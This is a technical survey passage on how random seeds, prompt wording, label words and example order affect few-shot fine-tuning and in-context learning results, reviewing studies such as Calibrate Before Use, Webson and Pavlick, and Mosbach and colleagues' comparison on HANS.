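All these experiments start from existing pre-trained weights. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models would vary even more if researchers repeated the pre-training too. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) tested this on small models in an artificial world, where pre-training takes little enough compute to run 278 times.

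Yang and Park first trained the models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but not on maps. They then fine-tuned the models to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The important test mixed cities from both groups.

The models' pre-training losses were all within 5% of each other, but their best accuracy on the mixed test during fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%. On the ordinary test, with cities from one group, the median accuracy was 89%, and models that failed the mixed test often did as well as those that passed. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually made much less difference than changing the pre-training seed, except for models in the middle of the range.

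The cause seems to be how a model represents the cities internally. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to match a good model's internal vectors, the models' accuracy on the mixed test rose to 27% and 28%. Training them to copy the good model's outputs instead left them near the bottom. The developers of Pythia-160M, a small language model, released versions with several pre-training seeds. Copying the internal vectors of a good version raised accuracy on a harder reasoning test from 25.6% to 40.3%.

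It isn't clear how large this effect is in ordinary language models. But it means many findings about "BERT" may be partly about one particular set of weights, and repeating the fine-tuning with more seeds can't show whether they are.

### Do seeds still matter for larger models?

The evidence from larger models is mixed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models with 21 to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. After weeks of comparing training recipes, they retrained one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured.

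The training set had 59,107 examples, so this wasn't a few-shot experiment. In the poor run, 41% of answers lacked the final line that the prompt asked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs. Other behaviour hardly depended on the seed, and all three models reasoned in Greek. With three runs, the standard deviation of 4.4 points is a rough estimate, and the true value could plausibly be from about 2 to 28 points.

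*Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) found much less variation in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, but in a baseline that trained them on random numbers instead of text. Over three runs with a small data budget, the standard deviations on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming were 0.3 to 0.8 points. The variation may be small because this training didn't change the models much.

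Behaviour that ordinary benchmarks don't measure may vary more between seeds than benchmark scores do. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), models fine-tuned on the same instructions with three different seeds differed moderately in their cognitive biases and slightly less in their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

### What this does to comparisons between methods

Suppose two few-shot methods each have a standard deviation of 6 points, and a researcher runs each of them five times. The standard error of the difference between their averages is

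$$\sqrt{\frac{6^2}{5}+\frac{6^2}{5}} \approx 3.8 \text{ points}$$

If one method averages 70% and the other 65%, the gap is only 1.3 standard errors. With so few runs, it would have to be almost 9 points to be significant at the 5% level. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs per method that would detect a true difference Δ 90% of the time, when the standard deviation is σ:

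$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

By this calculation, detecting a 5-point difference when the standard deviation is 6 takes 31 runs per method. They needed about 11 runs per recipe to confirm their own largest effect (6.3 points) and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points, both more than they had the resources to do.

Large effects are reliable even with few runs. On MNLI, Gao and colleagues found that prompt-based fine-tuning outperformed a classifier head by 22.5 points. They used only five samples per method, but the difference is more than seven times its standard error of about 3 points.

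Reporting only the best run is much worse than using too few runs. With a standard deviation of 6 points, the best of five runs is on average about 7 points above the method's true mean. A method could appear to beat an identical competitor by 7 points because its developers reported its best score and the competitor's average.

An easy way to improve the comparison is to train both methods on the same few-shot samples, so that an unlucky sample hurts both. If this gives their scores a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference with five runs falls from 3.8 to 2.7 points.

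## Prompt wording: changes that should not matter and changes that should

The wording of a template or prompt can change the results as much as the choice of random seed can. A model can fail by changing its answers when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, or by keeping its answers when the meaning does change. For example, given the premise "The managers near the scientist resigned" and the hypothesis "The scientist resigned", a model should give the same answer to "Does the second sentence follow from the first?" and "Can we infer the second sentence from the first?", but a different answer to "Is the second sentence shorter than the first?"

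Testing a model with only one kind of wording change can mislead, because a model that ignored the wording altogether would pass any test that used only changes that should not matter. For example, Utama and colleagues' four templates all gave about 84% on MNLI after fine-tuning, which could happen if the model understood all four or if it ignored them.

### How much the prompt mattered for GPT-3

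*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) measured how sensitive GPT-3 and GPT-2 are to prompt changes that should not matter. The study used in-context learning and varied the prompt's format, the choice of solved examples and their order.

Changing only the order of four film reviews from SST-2 in the prompt could raise the accuracy of a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters from 54.3% to 93.4%. In another case with two reviews, the model scored 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when it came second.

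To test the effect of format, the researchers wrote 15 versions of the prompt, including questions and answers, conversations, imitation web pages and different label words. Some formats gave higher average accuracy than others, but accuracy still depended heavily on which examples were in the prompt. Adding examples didn't reliably improve accuracy. On DBPedia, a task with 14 topics, the same model's accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one.

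Zhao and colleagues blame three biases:

- Majority label bias: the model favours labels that are frequent in the prompt. With a single example, it often just repeats that example's label, which explains the drop on DBPedia.
- Recency bias: it favours labels near the end. After three positive reviews and one negative one, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
- Common token bias: it favours words that are common in its pre-training text. On DBPedia, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the two topics were equally common.

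These biases mostly shift the probabilities towards one label, but the model can still rank the inputs well. With one prompt, GPT-3 classified too many reviews as positive at the usual cut-off of 50%, but a cut-off of 68% would have given 94% accuracy. RoBERTa's scores on HANS before fine-tuning are hard to interpret for the same reason.

### Calibrating the probabilities

Finding the best cut-off normally takes labelled data. Zhao and colleagues instead estimate the shift by giving the model an input with no content, such as "N/A", in place of the review. An unbiased model should call it positive and negative with equal probability. They then correct the probabilities for real inputs:

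$$\mathbf{q} = \text{softmax}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \mathbf{W} = \text{diag}(\mathbf{p}_{\text{cf}})^{-1}, \qquad \mathbf{b} = \mathbf{0}$$

**p** holds the label probabilities for the real input, and **p**_cf holds those for the content-free input. Multiplying by **W** divides each label's probability by its content-free probability. The softmax makes the results add up to 1 but doesn't change which label scores highest.

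With one two-example prompt, GPT-3 gave the input "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive and 38.2% of being negative. Suppose it gives a lukewarm review 55% for positive and 45% for negative, so its uncalibrated answer is "positive". Calibration divides each probability by the one for "N/A", which gives 0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89 for "positive" and 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18 for "negative", and the answer changes to "negative". For two labels, this is the same as raising the cut-off for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

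These are the results with four examples in the prompt, as means and standard deviations over five random sets of examples:

| Task | GPT-3 2.7B: before → after | GPT-3 175B: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 59.1 ± 10.2 → 79.9 ± 7.8 | 93.6 ± 3.3 → 94.3 ± 1.0 |
| AG News (topics) | 43.3 ± 8.3 → 71.1 ± 8.5 | 61.0 ± 10.9 → 85.9 ± 1.3 |
| CB (three-way NLI) | 43.5 ± 11.9 → 54.2 ± 4.7 | 45.2 ± 19.4 → 60.7 ± 6.7 |
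| RTE (two-way NLI) | 44.0 ± 1.4 → 54.5 ± 4.7 | 58.7 ± 11.9 → 60.4 ± 8.1 |

Calibration raised every mean, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. On RTE, the small model rose from below chance to 54.5%, only 1.8 points above the 52.7% it would score by always answering "entailment".

Some of the original variation also comes from how Zhao and colleagues drew the examples. They didn't balance the labels, and four random reviews from a balanced dataset include two positive and two negative ones only 37.5% of the time. Most of their SST-2 prompts were therefore probably unbalanced, which makes majority label bias more likely. A user could reduce this bias by choosing equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

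Balancing doesn't remove the effect of order. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested all 24 orders of four balanced SST-2 examples on models with between 0.1 and 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. A good order for one model was often bad for another. One order scored 88.7% with a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version. Calibration raised accuracy considerably, but the variation between orders remained high.

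### Templates that describe the wrong task

The second fault is harder to test, because researchers need wordings that ought to change the answer. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 templates for NLI in five categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructive | *Premise* Are we justified in saying that "*hypothesis*"? |
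| Moderately misleading | *Premise* Can that be paraphrased as: "*hypothesis*"? |
| Extremely misleading | *Premise* Is the sentiment positive? *Hypothesis* |
| Irrelevant | *Premise* Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "*Hypothesis*"? |
| Null | *Premise* *Hypothesis* |

They combined these with 13 sets of label words. Their main dataset was RTE. They trained most of the models by prompt-based fine-tuning on 4 to 256 examples, using four random seeds that also determined which examples were chosen. The smallest of these models was ALBERT, a relative of BERT with 235 million parameters. The others were several sizes of T5 and of T0, a version of T5 that had already been instruction-tuned, or fine-tuned on many tasks phrased as instructions. T0's training included hundreds of prompts but no NLI, and the T0++ variant was trained on more datasets. They put 16 examples in GPT-3's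 prompt and ran it with only one seed.

If a model uses the template as an instruction, it should do better with an instructive template than with the others. This table shows where that difference was statistically significant, with "yes" and "no" as the label words:

| Model | Examples | Better than moderately misleading? | Better than extremely misleading? | Better than irrelevant? | Better than null? |
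|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, 235M | 4–256 | yes | no | no | yes |
| T5, 770M | 4–256 | no | no | no | no |
| T5, 3B | 4–256 | yes | no | no | yes |
| T0, 3B | 4–256 | no | yes | no | yes |
| T5, 11B | 16 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| T0, 11B | 16 | no | yes | no | yes |
| T0++, 11B | 16 | yes | no | no | yes |
| GPT-3, 175B | 16 | no | no | no | yes |
| T0, 3B | 0 | no | no | no | yes |
| T0, 11B | 0 | no | yes | yes | yes |
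| T0++, 11B | 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

With examples, no model learned significantly faster from an instructive template than from a remark about zoning. Misleading templates weren't consistently more harmful when they were further from the real task. ALBERT did worse with moderately misleading templates than with extremely misleading ones, and the reverse was true for the 3B version of T0.

The test could have missed a small benefit from instructive templates. ALBERT's accuracy with 32 examples had a standard deviation of 6.3 points. If the runs are independent, comparing ten instructive templates with five irrelevant ones over four seeds gives a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a difference of three points could easily fail to reach significance. Webson and Pavlick accept that a lack of significance doesn't prove equality, and base their argument on how small the differences were.

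Like the instructive templates, the irrelevant ones put the hypothesis in quotation marks and followed it with a question mark. When Webson and Pavlick removed this punctuation, ALBERT and the 3B version of T0 did substantially worse with the irrelevant templates but not with the instructive ones. The punctuation may have marked the hypothesis as the sentence to judge. The words of the instructive templates apparently made that hint unnecessary, so they must have had some effect.

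T0++ was the only model that told all the categories apart, and it did so only without examples. Even then, some bad templates worked well. With "Is this grammatically correct?" between the two sentences, T0++ scored 78%, the same as with one of the proper instructions. All the RTE sentences are grammatical, so a model that followed this instruction would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%.

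### Label words mattered more

Webson and Pavlick then kept the template fixed and changed the label words. With ALBERT's best instructive template and 32 examples, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered median accuracy by 22.2 points, far more than switching between any of their template categories did. Arbitrary pairs, such as "cat" for entailment and "dog" for non-entailment, also slowed learning greatly.

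The models had more difficulty learning that "no" means entailment, so they were clearly using the words' usual meanings, which is desirable. But they also learned much more slowly with words that mean roughly the same as "yes" and "no", such as "agree" and "disagree", and the gap closed only at 256 examples. The models therefore reacted too little to the meaning of the template and too much to the choice between near-synonyms.

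The label words could matter more than the instruction. The 3B version of T0 learned faster from "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?" with the labels "yes" and "no" than from a proper NLI question with the labels "cat" and "dog". People would probably find the second prompt easier, since they would only need to work out which animal stands for which answer.

### Does indifference show misunderstanding?

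Fine-tuning rewards a model for disregarding a template that contradicts the examples. For example, the template might be "Is this French?" when the right answer is "yes" for every entailment and "no" for everything else. A sensible person would also follow the examples over the template. So equal accuracy with good and bad templates after fine-tuning doesn't show that the model misunderstood the template at the start.

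Webson and Pavlick argue that someone who understands an instruction should need fewer examples, much as Schick and Schütze's reader needs to be told that the task is about prices. But instructions had little room to help the models Webson and Pavlick tested. Without examples, every model outside the T0 family was only slightly better than chance even with a good template, so these models may have been unable to do NLI however clearly the template described it. After a few dozen examples, the labels already define the task. An instruction can make a visible difference only between these two points, and only if the model can use the description to make a better guess.

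An instruction is even less useful to a model that relies on word overlap. Webson and Pavlick doubt that shortcuts explain everything, because their models did reasonably well on HANS in preliminary tests. They also point out that they used the same training examples with every template within each seed, so shortcuts in the examples can't by themselves explain why some templates worked worse. They suggest that the template may influence which features of the examples a model learns, even if the model doesn't treat the template as an instruction.

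Tests without examples avoid most of these problems, but they need a comparison with people. Webson, Loo and colleagues (*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, 2023) gave crowd workers the same kinds of template. The test used only each person's first item, and nobody received feedback. For the misleading templates, the researchers chose sentence pairs for which the stated task and NLI had opposite answers, so they could tell from each response which task the person was doing.

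People can also do NLI under irrelevant instructions. In 2021, Webson and Pavlick found it hard to imagine a person scoring 72%, as T0++ did, with a template that inserted a complaint about Middle English inflections. In the later study, people scored 79%, although on pairs that the researchers had picked to be easy. T0++ scored 83% and GPT-4 75%. Doing well with an irrelevant template is therefore poor evidence that a model misunderstands instructions.

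When given misleading templates, people mostly followed the template's instructions, while T0++, Flan-T5 (another instruction-tuned model) and to a lesser extent GPT-3.5 tended to do NLI anyway. GPT-4 was closer to people overall but inconsistent. For example, when asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question every time, while GPT-4's answers all matched NLI instead. Each misleading template had only five test items, so the results for single templates are rough.

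### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

The older experiments compared the probabilities of particular label words, and the most probable label may differ from the answer the model would write on its own. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that such scoring methods produce much of the prompt sensitivity reported for newer models. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 12 templates on each of six benchmarks.

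On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they first scored the open models by the probabilities of the answer options. The accuracy of Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. They then let the models write their answers and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether each matched the correct one. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (They give the new range as 17 points, but 12 scores with that standard deviation can't span more than about 2.4, so they probably mean 1.7.)

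The rankings of models also became steadier. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. On GPQA, whose science questions are harder, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. A judge isn't always necessary, since on mathematics problems a program that recognises equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

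But average accuracy can stay stable across templates while individual answers change, as can also happen across random seeds. Hua and colleagues also had people check one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. Whether the answer was right depended on the template for 27% of all the questions and 48% of those from GPQA. The models always output their most probable next word, so random sampling can't explain this. Scoring seems to account for most of the variation in average accuracy, but many individual answers still depend on the wording.

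Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that across four models from two families, a single template was rarely the best or worst for every example. The combination of template and example accounted for 54% of the variation in results for individual examples, and for more than 70% on some tasks. Training on several phrasings is a common remedy, but for 57% of the trainable parameters, at least two phrasings pushed the value in opposite directions. Methods that resolve these conflicts nearly halved the variation per example in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy.

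Some tests of prompt wording don't require marking answers right or wrong. In *When Stability Fails*, a 2026 paper on scientific decisions, models chose 20 genes from the same list under two similar prompts. The two selections were almost the same for some models but barely overlapped for others, even where each prompt gave very stable results when repeated. Repeating a prompt is therefore not a good way to check whether its wording matters.

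Model judges can also be sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compares two equivalent instructions for judging which of two responses is better. GPT-4o mini preferred the same response with both instructions on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1 mini did so on seven. This doesn't undermine Hua and colleagues' method, because ten questions is a very small sample and choosing the better response is usually harder than checking an answer against a known solution.

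### Frontier models and small changes

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured several kinds of small change, including typos, stray characters around the prompt, added context and paraphrases. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in points, from the original prompt to the worst variant of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model | Typos, spacing and similar | Stray characters | Added context | Paraphrases |
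|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Except in GPT-5, paraphrasing did very little harm, which fits Hua and colleagues' results. Typos and similar changes lowered every model's scores, and the largest models were not much more robust than the smallest. However, picking the worst of several variants exaggerates the drops, because some variants will score lower by chance. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions clearer.

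Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt. If *aᵢ* is the share of variants on which a model gets question *i* right, and *ā* is its overall accuracy, the estimate for one benchmark is

$$\text{brittleness} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i(1-a_i)}{\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}$$

Suppose a model always gets 80 of 100 questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and gets each of the other 10 right on half of its variants. Its accuracy is 85%, and its brittleness is 0.025 / 0.1275, or about 20%. Measured brittleness was roughly 50% for most open models and more than 25% for the commercial models. These figures are upper limits, because each model answered each variant only once and its answers may vary by chance.

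A single type of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, though even two nearly equal models changing places would count.

Other work has found frontier models to be very stable when the prompt wording changes. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance test. One prompt just asked for the answer, another assigned the role of an expert and prescribed a method, and a third allowed only a letter in reply. With these prompts, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. For both models, statistical tests ruled out differences of more than two points between prompts.

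The two studies may be compatible. Ku changed the instructions but not the questions, and the score of a model that gets 98% right has little room to vary. GPT-5 also reasoned before answering in Ku's study, whereas Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal thinking. It's unclear how much the reasoning contributed. When Romanou and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, three kinds of damaged wording still lowered its score by an average of 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 without that reasoning.

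Ku's results also show how a small test can make a model seem sensitive to prompt wording. On a separate test of 77 questions, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% with the three prompts, a significant difference. On the 1,037 questions, it scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%.

The order of examples seems to matter less than it did for GPT-3. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and the small commercial model GPT-5 nano, using ten sets of examples, each in ten orders. Changing the order gave an average standard deviation of 2.0 points, compared with 2.3 for changing the examples. Order still matters almost as much as the choice of examples, but both effects are now modest on average. Some of the remaining variation may be chance, since each test had only 500 questions.

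### Do current models follow changed instructions?

There is less evidence on the second fault. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) introduces a benchmark of instructions that go against the conventions models learn in training, and calls a model's difficulty in departing from those conventions "cognitive inertia". *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) describes a more controlled test for small models. Each model gets the same input twice, once with a normal instruction and once with an instruction that sets a different objective. A model that gives the normal task's correct answer both times has ignored the change. Unlike a comparison of overall accuracy, this test can distinguish a model that can't do the task from one that does the wrong task well.

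Reversed label words remain a problem for some small models, at least when the examples are in the prompt. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave models with 1 to 12 billion parameters up to eight examples with systematically wrong labels, such as "NEG" for positive reviews. Llama 3.1 8B followed the reversed labels on 52.6% of SST-2 reviews, close to chance. On SNLI, where each of the three labels was replaced by the next, it followed the new scheme only 23.8% of the time. The paper's main result, that models never override a label's meaning, holds by definition, because the paper counts an override only when an answer matches both the true label and the reversed one, and no answer can match both.

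*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports the opposite result from a similar test. All the models learned the flipped labels, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. The difference may come from Krishna Kumar's prompts, which still told the model to classify each review's sentiment as "POS" or "NEG" while the examples showed the reverse. To follow the examples, a model had to disobey the written instruction, so a model that didn't reverse the labels may still have understood the prompt.

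## Fine-tuning against in-context examples in models of the same size

In-context learning doesn't change the model's weights, so a few unrepresentative examples can't overwrite what the model learned in pre-training. This is a good reason to expect in-context learning to be less prone to shortcuts than fine-tuning. Two large studies from 2022 seemed to confirm this, but they compared large models using in-context learning with much smaller fine-tuned models.

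### Why in-context learning looked safer

Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, gave GPT-3 16 random examples from MNLI or QQP and tested it on HANS and PAWS. They compared it with BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on the full training sets:

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 340 million parameters | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa, 354 million parameters | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |
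| GPT-3, 16 examples in the prompt | 77.6% | 75.3% | 83.5% | 73.7% |

They concluded that GPT-3 was more robust, because its accuracy was only 2.3 points lower on HANS than on MNLI, while RoBERTa's was 12.0 points lower. But RoBERTa was still slightly more accurate on HANS. The drop in accuracy is also a poor measure of robustness, because guessing scores higher on HANS than on MNLI. A model that always answered "entailment" would score about 17 points higher on HANS than on MNLI, so it would look extremely robust by this measure.

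The PAWS result is more impressive, although always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 70%. With four examples instead of 16, GPT-3 scored 80.5% on PAWS and 78.2% on QQP. The extra 12 examples raised the ordinary score (QQP) and lowered the challenge score (PAWS), as larger training samples did for RoBERTa-large in Utama and colleagues' experiments. This is only one comparison, so the change could be due to the particular examples drawn.

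GPT-3 hadn't escaped the shortcuts in HANS either:

| Shortcut | Shortcut gives the right answer | Shortcut gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 87.9% | 96.9% |
| Subsequence | 84.0% | 53.7% |
| Constituent | 87.2% | 42.2% |

Si and colleagues think these biases most likely come from pre-training. Leaving the weights unchanged doesn't guarantee robustness, since another GPT-3 model they tested, with 175 billion parameters, scored only 42.4% on PAWS with 16 examples.

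Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, compared more than 350 models. They adapted most of them with SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested them on 15 other question-answering datasets. Models that do better on SQuAD usually do better on the others too, so they measured how far a model exceeds what its SQuAD score predicts:

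$$\text{effective robustness} = F_{\text{new}} - \beta(F_{\text{SQuAD}})$$

*F* is the F1 score, and β is the trend among fully fine-tuned models. For example, if fully fine-tuned models that score 70 on SQuAD typically average 45 on the other datasets, a model that scores 70 on SQuAD and averages 50 on the others has an effective robustness of 5.

Models used zero-shot or with examples in the prompt were well above the trend. Few-shot prompt-based fine-tuning was also above the trend, but by less in GPT-style models as the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024. The best fully fine-tuned model scored about the same as the best in-context model on the 15 new datasets and more than ten points higher on SQuAD. As with HANS, the fine-tuned model dropped more because it started from a higher score. These datasets differ in topic and source, so they also don't test word overlap directly.

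### Matching the size of the models

GPT-3 has about 500 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large, and Si and colleagues gave it 16 examples, whereas RoBERTa had a full training set. Either difference could explain the results. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) removed both differences by testing the two methods on the same models with the same number of examples.

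They took seven OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, which Meta had pre-trained on the same text. They either fine-tuned a model on 16 examples or put 16 examples in its prompt, and repeated this for ten random draws. The examples came from RTE (two-way entailment), from MNLI without its neutral pairs, or from QQP. They tested the models given RTE or MNLI examples on the lexical overlap pairs in HANS, and those given QQP examples on PAWS.

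In the main comparison, the fine-tuning template only added a question mark, while the in-context prompts used a fuller template that asked "Yes or No?". The difference probably favored in-context learning, if anything, since the largest model did better in context with fuller templates.

Fine-tuning also produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, and someone has to choose one. The table shows fine-tuning's average lead over in-context learning on HANS, in points, for two ways of choosing:

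| Parameters | RTE, chosen by RTE accuracy | RTE, chosen by HANS accuracy | MNLI, chosen by MNLI accuracy | MNLI, chosen by HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | +2 | +3 | +1 | +5 |
| 2.7 billion | +3 | +11 | +1 | +4 |
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +15 | +9 | +12 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +14 | +8 | +11 |
| 30 billion | −2 | +6 | 0 | +10 |

When checkpoints were chosen by ordinary accuracy, fine-tuning was well ahead at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, and the two methods were about equal at the other sizes. The older finding reappears when the models differ in size. The 30-billion-parameter model with examples in its prompt beat the fine-tuned 350-million-parameter model by 9 points when the examples came from RTE and by 7 when they came from MNLI.

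Fine-tuning could beat in-context learning without producing an accurate model. With examples in its prompt, the largest model averaged 60.5% on HANS for RTE and 56.7% for MNLI. Adding the differences to these figures gives only about 64% and 61% for the best fine-tuned size, 13 billion parameters. In-context learning was at chance in every model up to 6.7 billion parameters, so fine-tuning's lead at that size mostly reflects the failure of the prompt examples to help. A model could rely heavily on the shortcut and still score 64%, by getting 95% of the entailment pairs and 33% of the others right.

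Mosbach and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that fine-tuning outperformed in-context learning in the 30-billion-parameter model on both ordinary and challenge tests. With checkpoints chosen by ordinary accuracy, fine-tuning had no lead on HANS and was 6 points behind on MNLI. With checkpoints chosen by HANS accuracy, it led on HANS but was 10 points behind on MNLI. The experiment does show that in-context learning has no general advantage on HANS when the models are the same size.

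The RTE experiment gave similar results with five Pythia models, again using checkpoints chosen by ordinary accuracy. From the smallest model (410 million parameters) to the largest (12 billion), fine-tuning's lead over in-context examples on HANS was 2, 5, 0, 8 and 6 points. In OPT, fine-tuning with a new classifier head also improved with size, though it did worse overall than fine-tuning with a template. Training only LoRA's small added matrices gave about the same results as updating all the weights.

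### Choosing a checkpoint by its challenge score

Choosing a checkpoint by its HANS accuracy and then reporting its accuracy on the same pairs overstates how well fine-tuning works, because it selects checkpoints that score well by chance. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on RTE, this raised fine-tuning's lead from 3 points to 11. In-context learning has no checkpoints, so it gets no equivalent benefit unless the researcher also picks the best prompt by its HANS score.

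When Mosbach and colleagues chose checkpoints by ordinary accuracy, only the largest models did well on HANS. Using the last checkpoint instead often worked for models trained on RTE but usually gave poor HANS scores after training on MNLI. Even choosing by ordinary accuracy isn't strictly few-shot, because they used whole validation sets, which have far more than 16 labelled examples. They acknowledge that someone with that many labels would do better to train on them.

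They then tested whether a small challenge set would be enough to choose a checkpoint. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model on 128 examples with three different samples, and measured its HANS accuracy throughout training on all the pairs and on 50 random ones. The two measurements had a correlation of 0.99. (The text describes this as training on MNLI, but the caption of the plot has RTE.)

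Accuracy measured on fifty examples has a standard error of about 7 points, so it can distinguish a checkpoint at 50% from one at 80% but not one at 70% from one at 75%. The method worked because accuracy changed so much during training, with dramatic changes after about 75 steps in some runs. The method also depends on knowing which shortcut to test for.

### More training examples

Mosbach and colleagues also fine-tuned on up to 128 examples. In the smallest models, ordinary accuracy rose but HANS accuracy stayed low. In the larger ones, HANS accuracy improved too, whichever way they chose the checkpoint. RoBERTa-large, by contrast, got worse on HANS with more examples, and they attribute the difference to its size.

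That is plausible, since the OPT model of about the same size also failed to improve. But the ranges of example counts hardly overlap, because Utama and colleagues used up to 1,536 examples. Removing the neutral pairs from MNLI probably didn't cause the improvement, although it could have mattered because many non-entailment pairs in HANS are neutral rather than contradictory. When Mosbach and colleagues kept the neutral pairs and merged them with the contradictions, ordinary and HANS accuracy rose together even more closely.

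A model also doesn't have to be large to do well on HANS. When Tu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on all of MNLI, it did much better on HANS than OPT did on average with 16 examples. A larger model may need fewer examples to start using grammar, much as Warstadt and colleagues found that models with more pre-training needed fewer counter-examples.

### Poor results on paraphrases

The QQP experiments can't show which method is more robust, because hardly any model learned the task. With examples in its prompt, the largest OPT model averaged 42.0% on QQP, where always giving the most common label scores 63.2%. Only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models beat that baseline. On PAWS, the largest model averaged 49.8% with examples in its prompt, while always giving the most common label scores 71.8%.

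Mosbach and colleagues suggest that OPT was too small, since GPT-3 had done much better in context. Another possible cause is the label words. According to their description, "Yes" stood for non-duplicate questions and "No" for duplicates. Unless this is a slip in the text, the words had the opposite of their natural meaning, and one template even asked whether both questions ask the same thing. Webson and Pavlick had found that swapping "yes" and "no" greatly slows learning.

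### Examples in a prompt can also teach a shortcut

Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, tested a model with 530 billion parameters on HANS. It scored 51.6% with no examples, 60.0% with one and 73.2% with a few. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, stayed near 50% regardless of how many examples it was given.

These prompts contained examples from HANS rather than MNLI, so the scores aren't comparable with GPT-3's. Smith and colleagues normally took the prompt examples from HANS templates other than the one they were testing. When they removed this restriction, accuracy rose substantially as they added examples. With the restriction, adding examples tended to lower accuracy, although the fully trained model could still benefit. They describe this as a first sign that in-context learning doesn't automatically avoid overfitting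 to a narrow set of examples.

Part of the gain from the first examples was unrelated to grammar. Two examples taught the model what kind of answer to give, raising its total probability for "True" and "False" from 70% to 100%. They also corrected some of its strong initial preference for one label. Using two entailment examples instead of a mixture raised accuracy from 70.2% to about 73%, and also adjusting the cut-off raised the best result to 78.6%. As with GPT-3 on film reviews, the model could distinguish the pairs better than its raw answers showed.

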